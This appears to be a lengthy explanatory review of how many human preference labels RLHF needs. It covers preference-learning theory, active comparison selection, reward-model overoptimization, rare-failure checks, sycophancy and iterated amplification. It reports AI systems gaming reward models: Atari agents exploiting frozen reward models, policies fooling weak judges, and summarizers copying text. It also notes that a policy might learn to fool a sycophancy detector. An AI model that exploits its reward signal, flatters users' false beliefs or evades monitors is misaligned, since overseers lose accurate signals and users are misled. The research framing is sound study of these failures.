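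In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) studied an agent that tries two policies from the same starting point in each round and learns only which of the two episodes a person preferred. The reward must be smooth, but it needn't be a weighted sum of a few known features. They prove that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, so the agent can eventually learn a near-optimal policy without seeing a score for any single step.

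The guaranteed rate is slow, however. After K rounds, the average loss is at most proportional to K^(−a), ignoring logarithms, where

a = (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1))

and β is larger for smoother functions and smaller for inputs with more dimensions. If β is 3, a is 1/6, and halving the guaranteed loss takes 64 times as many comparisons. If β is 2, it takes 4,096 times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better method could learn faster. Every round also needs a label, so their result shows how little information a label can contain, not how few labels an agent needs.

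### Real raters and deep networks

Most of these proofs assume a known formula for how the difference in reward between two outcomes determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Wang, Liu and Jin show that without one, even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best policy. For example, suppose a rater prefers outcome A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 80 percent and A to C 90 percent. The agent can have B for certain or take a gamble that gives A three times out of four and C otherwise. The gamble is better if B is worth 1 point less than A and 2 points more than C, but B is better if it is worth 1 point less than A and 5 points more than C. Both sets of rewards can fit the percentages under different formulas, and asking the same questions again won't show which set is right.

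A rater who never makes mistakes causes the same problem. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the answers show the order of the outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps. Noise increases the number of labels needed, but without it the program could not estimate those sizes.

No reward function can fit preferences that go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Wang, Liu and Jin point to experiments in which people had such preferences. They suggest aiming instead for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If each option in the circle always beats the next, that policy picks each one a third of the time.

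Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also assume that the features are fixed, as if training changed only a network's last layer, but they note that a deep network's features can change during reward training. Under the formula, a last layer with 4,000 features would need about 400,000 comparisons to bring the square root down to 0.1. Language models improve with far fewer, so the number of features probably overstates how complicated the preferences are.

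The formulas are therefore a poor way to set a labeling budget, but they can help explain why one was too small. If performance is still improving slowly, more labels should help, and so might more consistent raters or a simpler reward model. If it has stopped improving, the two options in each pair may not differ in something that matters, in which case more pairs of the same kind would waste the raters' time.

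## Label efficiency in language models

An untrained simulated robot moves at random, so it has to learn both that people want a backflip and how to do one. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. After that it can already write a polite letter, a rude letter or a legal brief, so labels mainly have to show it which kind of writing people want.

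If one in 16 of a pretrained model's answers to a question is the kind people want, picking out that kind takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. A network without pretraining would produce random strings of word fragments, and raters could compare those for years without seeing a good answer.

In recent experiments, better training methods and better questions reportedly cut the number of labels needed by a further factor of six or more, but AI systems supplied most of the labels.

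### How much pretraining leaves to learn

The strongest form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style to use. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a pretrained model on 1,000 example answers and found that it then followed instructions well.

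Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by asking how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model, whose size doesn't count toward the program's length. Nobody can compute the shortest such program, so they searched for short ones, built from compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights.

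A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math problems to 72.2 percent. None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6 percent unaided. Pretraining was essential. With its best program, an untrained seven-billion-parameter network reached 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version.

These sizes don't translate directly into numbers of labels. The researchers measured only the size of the finished program, and finding a short program may take a lot of data. None of the experiments used comparisons. The best scores on following instructions took programs of over a megabyte, which fits the critics' objection that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. If a model needs that much information, comparisons would supply it slowly, since each carries at most one bit.

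### Comparison counts in the early systems

The first language models trained with RLHF used about as many labels as the Atari agents for simple tasks and many more for harder ones. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported good results from 5,000 comparisons for continuing text in a particular style, but used 60,000 for summarizing. Its follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used about 65,000. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described an early Anthropic chat assistant. The public version of that assistant's data, which Cercola and colleagues used, has about 112,000 training comparisons.

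The Anthropic researchers found that their reward models' accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If a doubling adds two percentage points, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 adds 6.6 points, and gaining another 6.6 requires a million labels in total.

On such a flat curve, a small improvement in accuracy corresponds to a large saving in labels. A new method that raised accuracy by 6.6 points at 10,000 labels could be credited with a tenfold saving. On a task where performance rises steeply with labels, a tenfold saving would require a much larger improvement.

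### Four ways to spend the same labels

The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported in March 2026 came from experiments with a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, which had already trained on example answers. The researchers had 200,000 questions on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one comparison per question in batches of 64. They tested four training methods:

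- Offline training collects every label on the starting model's answers, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic training stops after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far. The newly trained language model writes the next set of answers.
- Online training adjusts both models a little after every batch.
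- Information-directed training works like online training but also chooses which two answers the rater compares.

With 200,000 labels, periodic training refreshes the model about eight times and online training about 3,100 times. After 20,000 labels, periodic training has not yet refreshed it.

The researchers measured performance as a win rate, the average probability that a rater would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 1,000 new questions. Information-directed training with fewer than 20,000 labels performed as well as offline training with 200,000. Earlier methods that selected their comparisons had reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of questions.

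Online training would be hard to schedule with real raters, because the 20,000 labels arrive in 313 batches and the model can't write the next batch of answers until people have judged the previous batch. If 64 people worked at once and took two minutes per label, the labeling would take at least ten hours, and one slow rater would hold up everyone else.

### A small push that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Stopping before the collapse, or training more slowly to delay it, gave up some of the possible improvement. Asghari and colleagues avoided it with a small change to the training signal. For an answer Y compared with an answer Y′, the signal is

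p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer Y, and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes the answer more likely and a negative signal makes it less likely.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 70 percent chance of beating answer B. The program trains on the pair in both orders, so without the nudge, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. An illustrative nudge of 0.05 raises these to +0.25 and −0.15.

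The study shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that making an answer less probable doesn't determine what replaces it, and the replacement could be worse. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about negative signals and reports that multiplying negative rewards by a number below 1 also made training more stable.

The separate reward model also helped. Versions that trained the language model directly on the labels did only somewhat better than offline training. A reward model can score all 16 answers to each question, so the program can also train on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, even for questions that no rater sees.

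### The most disputed pair among sixteen answers

Information-directed training takes the 120 possible pairs of sixteen answers and shows the rater the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward models disagrees most. The Atari study used the same rule with three models and got mixed results.

The members of the ensemble share one large network, and each adds two small ones, because a hundred separate nine-billion-parameter models would take far too much computation. Together, the small networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5 percent. One of each pair has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the labels. Where there are many similar labels, the second network learns to cancel out the random one, so the members' predictions agree. The predictions still differ where similar labels are few, because the random networks are not fully cancelled.

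One question in the study asks whether a remark about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rater's choice between them would provide almost no information. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading of the remark is right. The program picks only the answers, and the researchers suggest choosing questions as a next step.

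### The projected thousandfold gain

The projection that a million labels with information-directed training would match a billion offline ones comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a is the number at which the trained model wins half its comparisons with the starting model. The term 0.5(n/a)^(−b) is the share of comparisons the trained model still loses, which falls faster with n when b is larger.

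To match n labels with the new method, offline training needs N labels, where the two loss rates are equal:

(N/a_offline)^(−b_offline) = (n/a_new)^(−b_new)

Writing k for b_new / b_offline and solving for N gives

N = a_offline × (n/a_new)^k

The gain, N/n, is proportional to n^(k − 1). It grows with n when k is greater than 1, meaning that the new method's losses shrink faster with each additional label.

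The two published gains are enough to work out k. From 20,000 labels to a million, n rises 50-fold and the gain rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000:

50^(k − 1) = 100

k = 1 + ln 100 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2

The new method's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline one. If offline training needed 1,000 times as many labels to halve its loss rate, the new method would need about 24 times as many to halve its own.

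The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at a million labels is about 230 with a ratio of 1.8, 500 with a ratio of 2.0, and about 2,400 with a ratio of 2.4. The projection also depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times as many labels as the researchers tested. At a minute per comparison, a billion labels would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work, so nobody is likely to check the projection with human raters.

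The formula also assumes that the win rate can approach 100 percent. Some questions have one short correct answer that the starting model already gives. If 10 percent of the questions are like this, raters will split evenly on them and the win rate can't exceed 95 percent. The better method would reach that limit first, and its advantage in labels would then start to shrink.

The tenfold gain was measured with labels from a simulated rater. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to pick one at random. The labels therefore contained mistakes, but only of the kind that the method's own reward model assumes. Human raters also disagree with one another and make consistent errors, such as favoring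 longer answers.

The simulator also judged the final win rates, so a model that learned to exploit one of its quirks would appear to improve. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models trained on labels from a weak judge often won over 90 percent of comparisons according to that judge while losing more than ten percentage points on standard tests of ability. The Gemini-based simulator is much stronger, which makes a failure of that size less likely, but Asghari and colleagues report only win rates.

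### Pairs with a clear difference in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also chose which answers to compare, but found that the most uncertain pairs worked poorly for training a language model directly. They had 30 open models from 12 families answer each question. An ensemble estimated each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, and a program picked two answers for a judge to compare. The judge, a large language model, scored answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions.

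Two proposed rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, choose pairs of answers that are likely to differ widely in quality. DeltaUCB compares the most optimistic estimate for one answer with the most pessimistic estimate for another. Suppose answer A's quality probably lies between 5 and 7, B's between 2 and 8, and C's between 1 and 3. B could beat C by as much as 7, more than in any other pair, so DeltaUCB chooses B and C. DRTS draws random scores from the estimated ranges and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

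The researchers used each set of labels to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the labeled pairs without a reward model. They also trained a separate reward model on the same labels. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on standard tests.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per question | Gain of language model | Gain of reward model |
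|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large model's answer over small model's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with the two new rules were better than those trained on 60,000 random ones. The claim that the rules need only one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the results of using the full set without active selection.

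The method in the last row of the table used no labels. It treated a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and it produced the best language model in the table. Most of its lead came from one test of general chat quality, and it did much worse with two other training algorithms. Still, the result suggests that much of what models learned from DPO in these experiments was to write more like a strong model than a weak one, which hardly requires anyone's judgment. The sixfold saving over random labels is therefore less impressive, because this alternative needed no labels.

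The poor result for uncertain pairs may differ from the Google DeepMind study's result because the two studies used the labels differently. DPO learns from the labeled pair itself, so it helps if one answer is clearly better. Asghari and colleagues used the labels mainly to improve a reward model, which then picked the best and worst answers for the language model to learn from. A close comparison between two good answers can improve the reward model even if it would teach the language model little. In the table, uncertain pairs did slightly better than random ones for reward models, which offers some support for this explanation, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

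### When random questions do as well

Oh and colleagues found no clear advantage in selecting comparisons over picking them at random. They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO and tried several AI judges, including three versions of GPT-5. Their method selected the questions on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs, and sometimes lower, while each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

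They think pretraining has already made the models so good that almost any pair of their answers is useful for training. Another possible reason is that all the answers to a question came from the same model, so even the widest gap between them was probably narrower than in a pool of 30 models of very different sizes. They tested only one selection rule and trained without the separate reward model that Asghari and colleagues found essential.

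Selecting pairs did prevent some failures. Training on random pairs occasionally ruined the weakest model, a two-billion-parameter Gemma, and its average score on general tests fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. With selected pairs, its average hardly changed. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for stronger models.

The language-model test by Cercola and colleagues gives weak evidence that choosing which pairs to compare works better than picking them at random. With 1,400 chosen comparisons, their reward model predicted 59.7 percent of a simulated rater's choices, compared with 56.1 percent for random pairs and 50 percent for guessing. The model had only 70 million parameters, so the result is little evidence about models with far more extensive pretraining.

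### Savings with human labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to correct an AI system's mistakes. GPT-4o first labeled every pair in a dataset, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model disagreed, or barely agreed, with GPT-4o's label. GPT-4o had often mislabeled these pairs, so humans relabeled some of them. The researchers gave the human labels extra weight, dropped many of the doubtful AI labels and repeated the process.

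The table shows how often the resulting language models beat their starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mixed sets used human labels for 6 percent of the dialogue data and 7 percent of the summaries.

| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
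| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement over full human labeling to the removal of noisy labels. The model trained only on GPT-4o's labels did worst, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that an AI judge favored models trained mostly on AI labels. Without human labels, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue was about 75 percent after five rounds. Adding human labels for 1 percent of the dataset in each round raised it to 87.7 percent.

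The datasets appear to have already contained these labels, so the experiment doesn't test how well people do when every question is hard. The saving also depends on an AI system labeling the easy cases correctly. GPT-4o could do that for everyday conversation and summaries, but it might not for specialized work.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, collected new judgments from people to adapt GPT-4o to individual users. After about ten comparisons each, users preferred the adapted answers to the standard ones 67 percent of the time.

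So few answers suffice because other people's labels have done most of the work. The researchers first train a network on comparisons from many users to find a small number of base reward functions, which might correspond to qualities such as brevity or warmth. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of these:

reward for user i = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

The base functions φ are the same for everyone, so a new user's answers only have to determine the J weights. The program picks each comparison to reduce the largest uncertainty about those weights. This matches the theoretical result that the number of labels depends on how complicated the unknown part of the goal is. If nobody in the original group cared about some quality, no base function is likely to represent it, and a new user who does care can't teach it to the model by answering more questions.

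The count of ten answers per user also excludes the labels in the original dataset. If that dataset took 50,000 comparisons, the average would be 510 labels per user for 100 users and just over ten for a million users.

### When more labels bring little gain

Collecting more comparisons can be a poor way to improve a model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from the SafeRLHF dataset beat one trained on 140,000 from the data used for Anthropic's early assistant. Larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. On a broader set of tests, more data often made no difference and sometimes made reward models worse. The choice of answers to compare can therefore matter more than the number of comparisons. This also means that a method that selects good comparisons from a poor dataset may look more efficient than it would on a better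 dataset.

*Does RLHF Scale?* offers mixed evidence on whether standard RLHF gains much from more preference data, although Asghari and colleagues cite it as evidence that the gain is small. In that study, Hou and colleagues trained language models on more than 200,000 questions, using a reward model to score the answers. Performance on math and coding tests rose quickly and then leveled off, although the reward model's scores kept rising. These questions needed no new human labels, so the plateau shows the limits of training against a fixed reward model. Similarly, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when training used 20 or 50 percent of the newly collected data instead of 10 percent, apparently because good questions were scarce.

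More data for the reward model helped in experiments by Hou and colleagues, at least in mathematics. They trained reward models on up to 11,000 problems with up to 40 solutions each, and tested how well the models picked the best of several new solutions. For the same total number of solutions, using more problems with fewer solutions each worked better. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

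The benefit of RLHF also shrank as the language model grew. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on reasoning tests by 4.4 points for a nine-billion-parameter model but only 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter model. Pretraining may have left the larger model less to gain, or the reward model may have been too weak to distinguish its good answers from its very good ones. More labels of the same quality would do little in the first case. The second might require better judges, because people would also have to distinguish those answers.

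## What a small number of labels leaves unlearned

Most of the savings described so far are in the number of labels an agent needs to reach a certain average score or win rate. An agent can do well on average and still have faults that a few thousand labels don't correct. It may discover bad behavior that the reward model scores highly, or fail badly in cases too rare to show up among the labels. Its raters may also share a mistaken idea of good behavior. Labeling throughout training corrects errors in the reward model fairly well. Ruling out rare failures takes far more labels than training does, and more labels from the same raters won't correct a mistake they share.

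### When training exploits the reward model

In one test for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the researchers gave each Atari agent 5,500 synthetic labels, all collected at the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same moves. A likely reason is that an untrained player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips showed many points lost and hardly any won.

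Labels go out of date in this way because of distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases a model receives.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained with a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Qbert, agents with recordings and 1,100 comparisons beat agents with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without recordings made no progress.

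Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. No game improved significantly, although having a good reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their game scores collapsed while their predicted reward climbed. In the original runs, new labels had corrected loopholes in the reward model soon after agents began to exploit them. Scores sometimes dropped for a while, but the researchers found lasting exploitation only when the labeling had stopped.

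### How much optimization a reward model can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can go before it starts to do harm. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then used these smaller models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

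As optimization continued, the true score rose, peaked and then fell, even though the small model's score kept going up. The researchers call this overoptimization. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged language model and grows as its answers become ones the original would rarely have given. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true improvement R followed these curves:

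Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more would lower the score.

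More labels raised the peak and reduced the later losses. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to √(ln M), because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and the labels can do no more than identify the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a large random sample is only slightly better than the best of a small one. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the number of labels by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent, from 2.5 to 3.6.

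The rater in the tests of this range was a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99 percent of the variation in peak scores, compared with 57 percent for a straight line. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

The theory also suggests how much optimization a given number of labels can support. The KL divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies choosing from at most about twice as many answers. This limit applies to comparisons chosen without knowing which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive labeling, human raters and actual policy training to future work.

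Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

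*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models as judges during training and found that larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But checkpoints from partway through a judge's training sometimes produced better policies than later ones, so training a judge for longer doesn't always make it safer to optimize against.

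### What it costs to keep labeling

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final true score rises by

βd ln k

Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such stages with a small language model and a simulated rater. Each stage added comparisons of new answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between predicted and true scores shrank, but the improvement leveled off after three stages, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The most reliable method was to train each reward model on all the labels so far and restart the language model from its original version.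 Language models that continued from the previous stage often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model. A laboratory may therefore have to repeat much of the training as well as pay for new labels.

Labeling during training is also hard to organize. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, retrained their reward model 19 times during a run and paused whenever the labels fell behind. A bug in any part of the system broke the whole run. The labeling company sometimes identified poor raters only after the reward model had trained on their answers. The effort seemed worthwhile for summaries, where raters preferred the results to those of a model trained on labels collected in advance about 65 percent of the time. Labeling during training made no difference for simple changes of style. The researchers planned to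 switch to collecting labels in large batches, which would give them time to check each batch.

Fresh labels also don't help if the training system misuses them. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the text that raters liked least received the highest reward. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run.

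### Failures too rare to appear among the labels

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its episodes, and a person checks n episodes picked at random. The chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n are clean, the 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 5,500 clean checks, the limit is 3/5,500, or about 0.055 percent. An agent that handles a million requests a day could still fail on about 545 of them.

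The 5,500 comparisons in an Atari run don't provide even this guarantee. Most of them show earlier versions of the agent, and a program chose them because the reward models disagreed about them. Preferring one clip to another also doesn't mean the rater found either free of faults. Even with proper random checks, the limit doubles if raters notice only half the failures. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Fixing the fault restarts the count, because the old checks don't apply to the retrained agent.

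The table shows how much work it takes to establish a lower failure rate, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 4 seconds each | Time at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 h 20 min | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 333 h | 150 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.7 years | 1,500 years |

These limits also hold only for the kind of cases in the sample, and optimization changes which cases come up. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to 0.055 percent of a language model's answers to each question. If best-of-n sampling draws 1,000 answers per question and keeps the one with the highest score, it will select one of these wrongly scored answers for 42 percent of questions. An error rate that looks negligible in random checks can therefore be disastrous in a reward model.

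### Searching for failures

A person can find failures much faster by looking where they are likely to occur. Suppose ten of a million recorded episodes contain a failure, and a program flags the 1,000 most suspicious episodes, including eight of the ten. A person who checks the flagged episodes will find eight failures, while checking 1,000 random episodes gives only about a 1 percent chance of finding any. Training a new agent against a frozen reward model can also reveal failures, and it exposed serious loopholes in three of the nine Atari games. Researchers can then add these failures to the training labels.

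But researchers can't infer a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because the flagged episodes aren't a random sample. The rule of three still applies to the episodes the program didn't flag. If a person checks 3,000 of those at random and finds no failures, there could still be about 1,000 failures among the rest. To conclude more than that, the researchers would have to know how likely their search was to catch a failure. They can estimate this by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds, but they can learn little this way about faults nobody has thought of.

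Results from a small test can, to a limited extent, be used to forecast risk in a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each question in a test, and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. Using 900 samples, the method predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of its misuse forecasts. Such forecasts could help a developer decide where to look more closely, but they are much too imprecise to certify a system as safe.

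### Mistakes that raters share

Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four pieces of text. Five thousand choices were enough to teach a language model to write in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

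After training on 60,000 human choices, the summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for the posts and 84 percent for the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the models' summaries.

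Copying has the advantage of accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 based on posts and 29 based on articles were accurate, compared with six of 30 for the original model. They had instructed raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. This explains why the models learned to copy, but not why raters preferred the copies to human summaries. The researchers suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, though they didn't test this directly. More labels didn't clearly help, since for Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time.

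Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that raters share. Suppose each rater has a 60 percent chance of preferring a copied summary to a better one in new words. With ten labels, there is a 63 percent chance that most of them favor the copy. With 100 labels, the chance rises to 97 percent, so the extra labels make the wrong conclusion more certain.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed a similar bias, in which raters favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. Their theory assumes unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of labels can't be the cause of the bias. They also show how training amplifies it. In a simple case where raters prefer agreement to correction 60 percent of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1, training multiplies the language model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^b, where b is the strength of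 optimization. A model that originally agreed 30 percent of the time would agree 39 percent of the time at b = 1 and 76 percent at b = 5.

The researchers measured how common the problem is by giving public reward models factual questions that included a user's wrong answer or mistaken objection. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Best-of-n sampling increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others.

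Raters can also mislead an agent by trying to help it. In the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, human raters favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in certain directions. This trapped agents in repetitive, useless behavior instead of encouraging them to explore. Human labels gave clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The overoptimization experiments with simulated raters can't reveal this kind of problem, because the simulated rater's verdict is correct by definition.

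The best remedy is to change the questions or check the raters rather than collect more of the same labels. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two raters who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that both problems are real. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But they haven't tested the penalty in training, and it requires a program that detects agreement, which the policy might learn to fool.

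Someone has to notice a shared mistake before they can correct it, but noticing it may not take many labels. Thirty careful readings would almost certainly have revealed that the summarizers were copying. This is a good argument for Christiano's proposal to combine many quick ratings with a few slow checks, at least for common mistakes that a careful reader can recognize.

### Average performance and reliability

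Measuring an average takes relatively few labels. About 1,000 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within three percentage points. For a video game or a writing style, the average may be all that matters, because a bad episode does little harm.

A test on a small random sample can be badly misleading when a single failure is expensive. Suppose an automated purchasing agent saves a company $1 on 9,999 of every 10,000 orders and loses $50,000 on the other. On average it loses about $4 per order. But a test on 1,000 random orders has a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, in which case the agent would appear to save $1 on every order.

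More capable agents could make such failures worse. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless. But they prove that, under certain conditions, if a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed objective that differs from what people want, it tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behavior would be safe under the same conditions. The result depends on the objective staying fixed, which is another reason to keep collecting labels, though new labels help only if people notice the problem in time. In recursive oversight, an undetected error can also spread, because one model's mistakes may become part of the next model's training signal.

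## What humans must supply in iterated amplification

In recursive oversight, people judge only part of the behavior that trains the agents, and AI systems judge the rest. The AI overseers also cost money to run, so the number of labels still matters. Paul Christiano's February 2016 proposal, ALBA, addresses this cost with semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The first experiments with iterated amplification, in 2018, needed between 6,000 and 24,000 labels per task, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. But those experiments used a hand-written program in place of a person, and the tasks were puzzles that break neatly into steps.

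### A chain of overseers

ALBA trains a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People oversee the training of the first agent, which is weaker than they are but much faster. Once trained, that agent gets far more time for each question, which makes it slow but more capable. With that extra time, it oversees the training of a second agent. The second agent oversees a third in the same way, and so on.

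Suppose the first agent can spot an obvious mistake in a page of accounts in one second. Given several minutes, it could check every line, recompute the totals and look for duplicate payments. Those checks are enough to judge a second agent that has only one second per page, and the second agent could learn to spot in that second mistakes that the first agent needed minutes to find.

An overseer that takes minutes to judge an action can't judge every action of an agent that acts in a second. ALBA therefore computes a reward only when the learner requests one, but the learner must also do well on episodes where it doesn't request one. People supply labels only for the weakest agent, so everything later agents learn about good behavior comes originally from those labels. Christiano warned that errors could compound from one agent to the next.

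### How many labels a developer can afford

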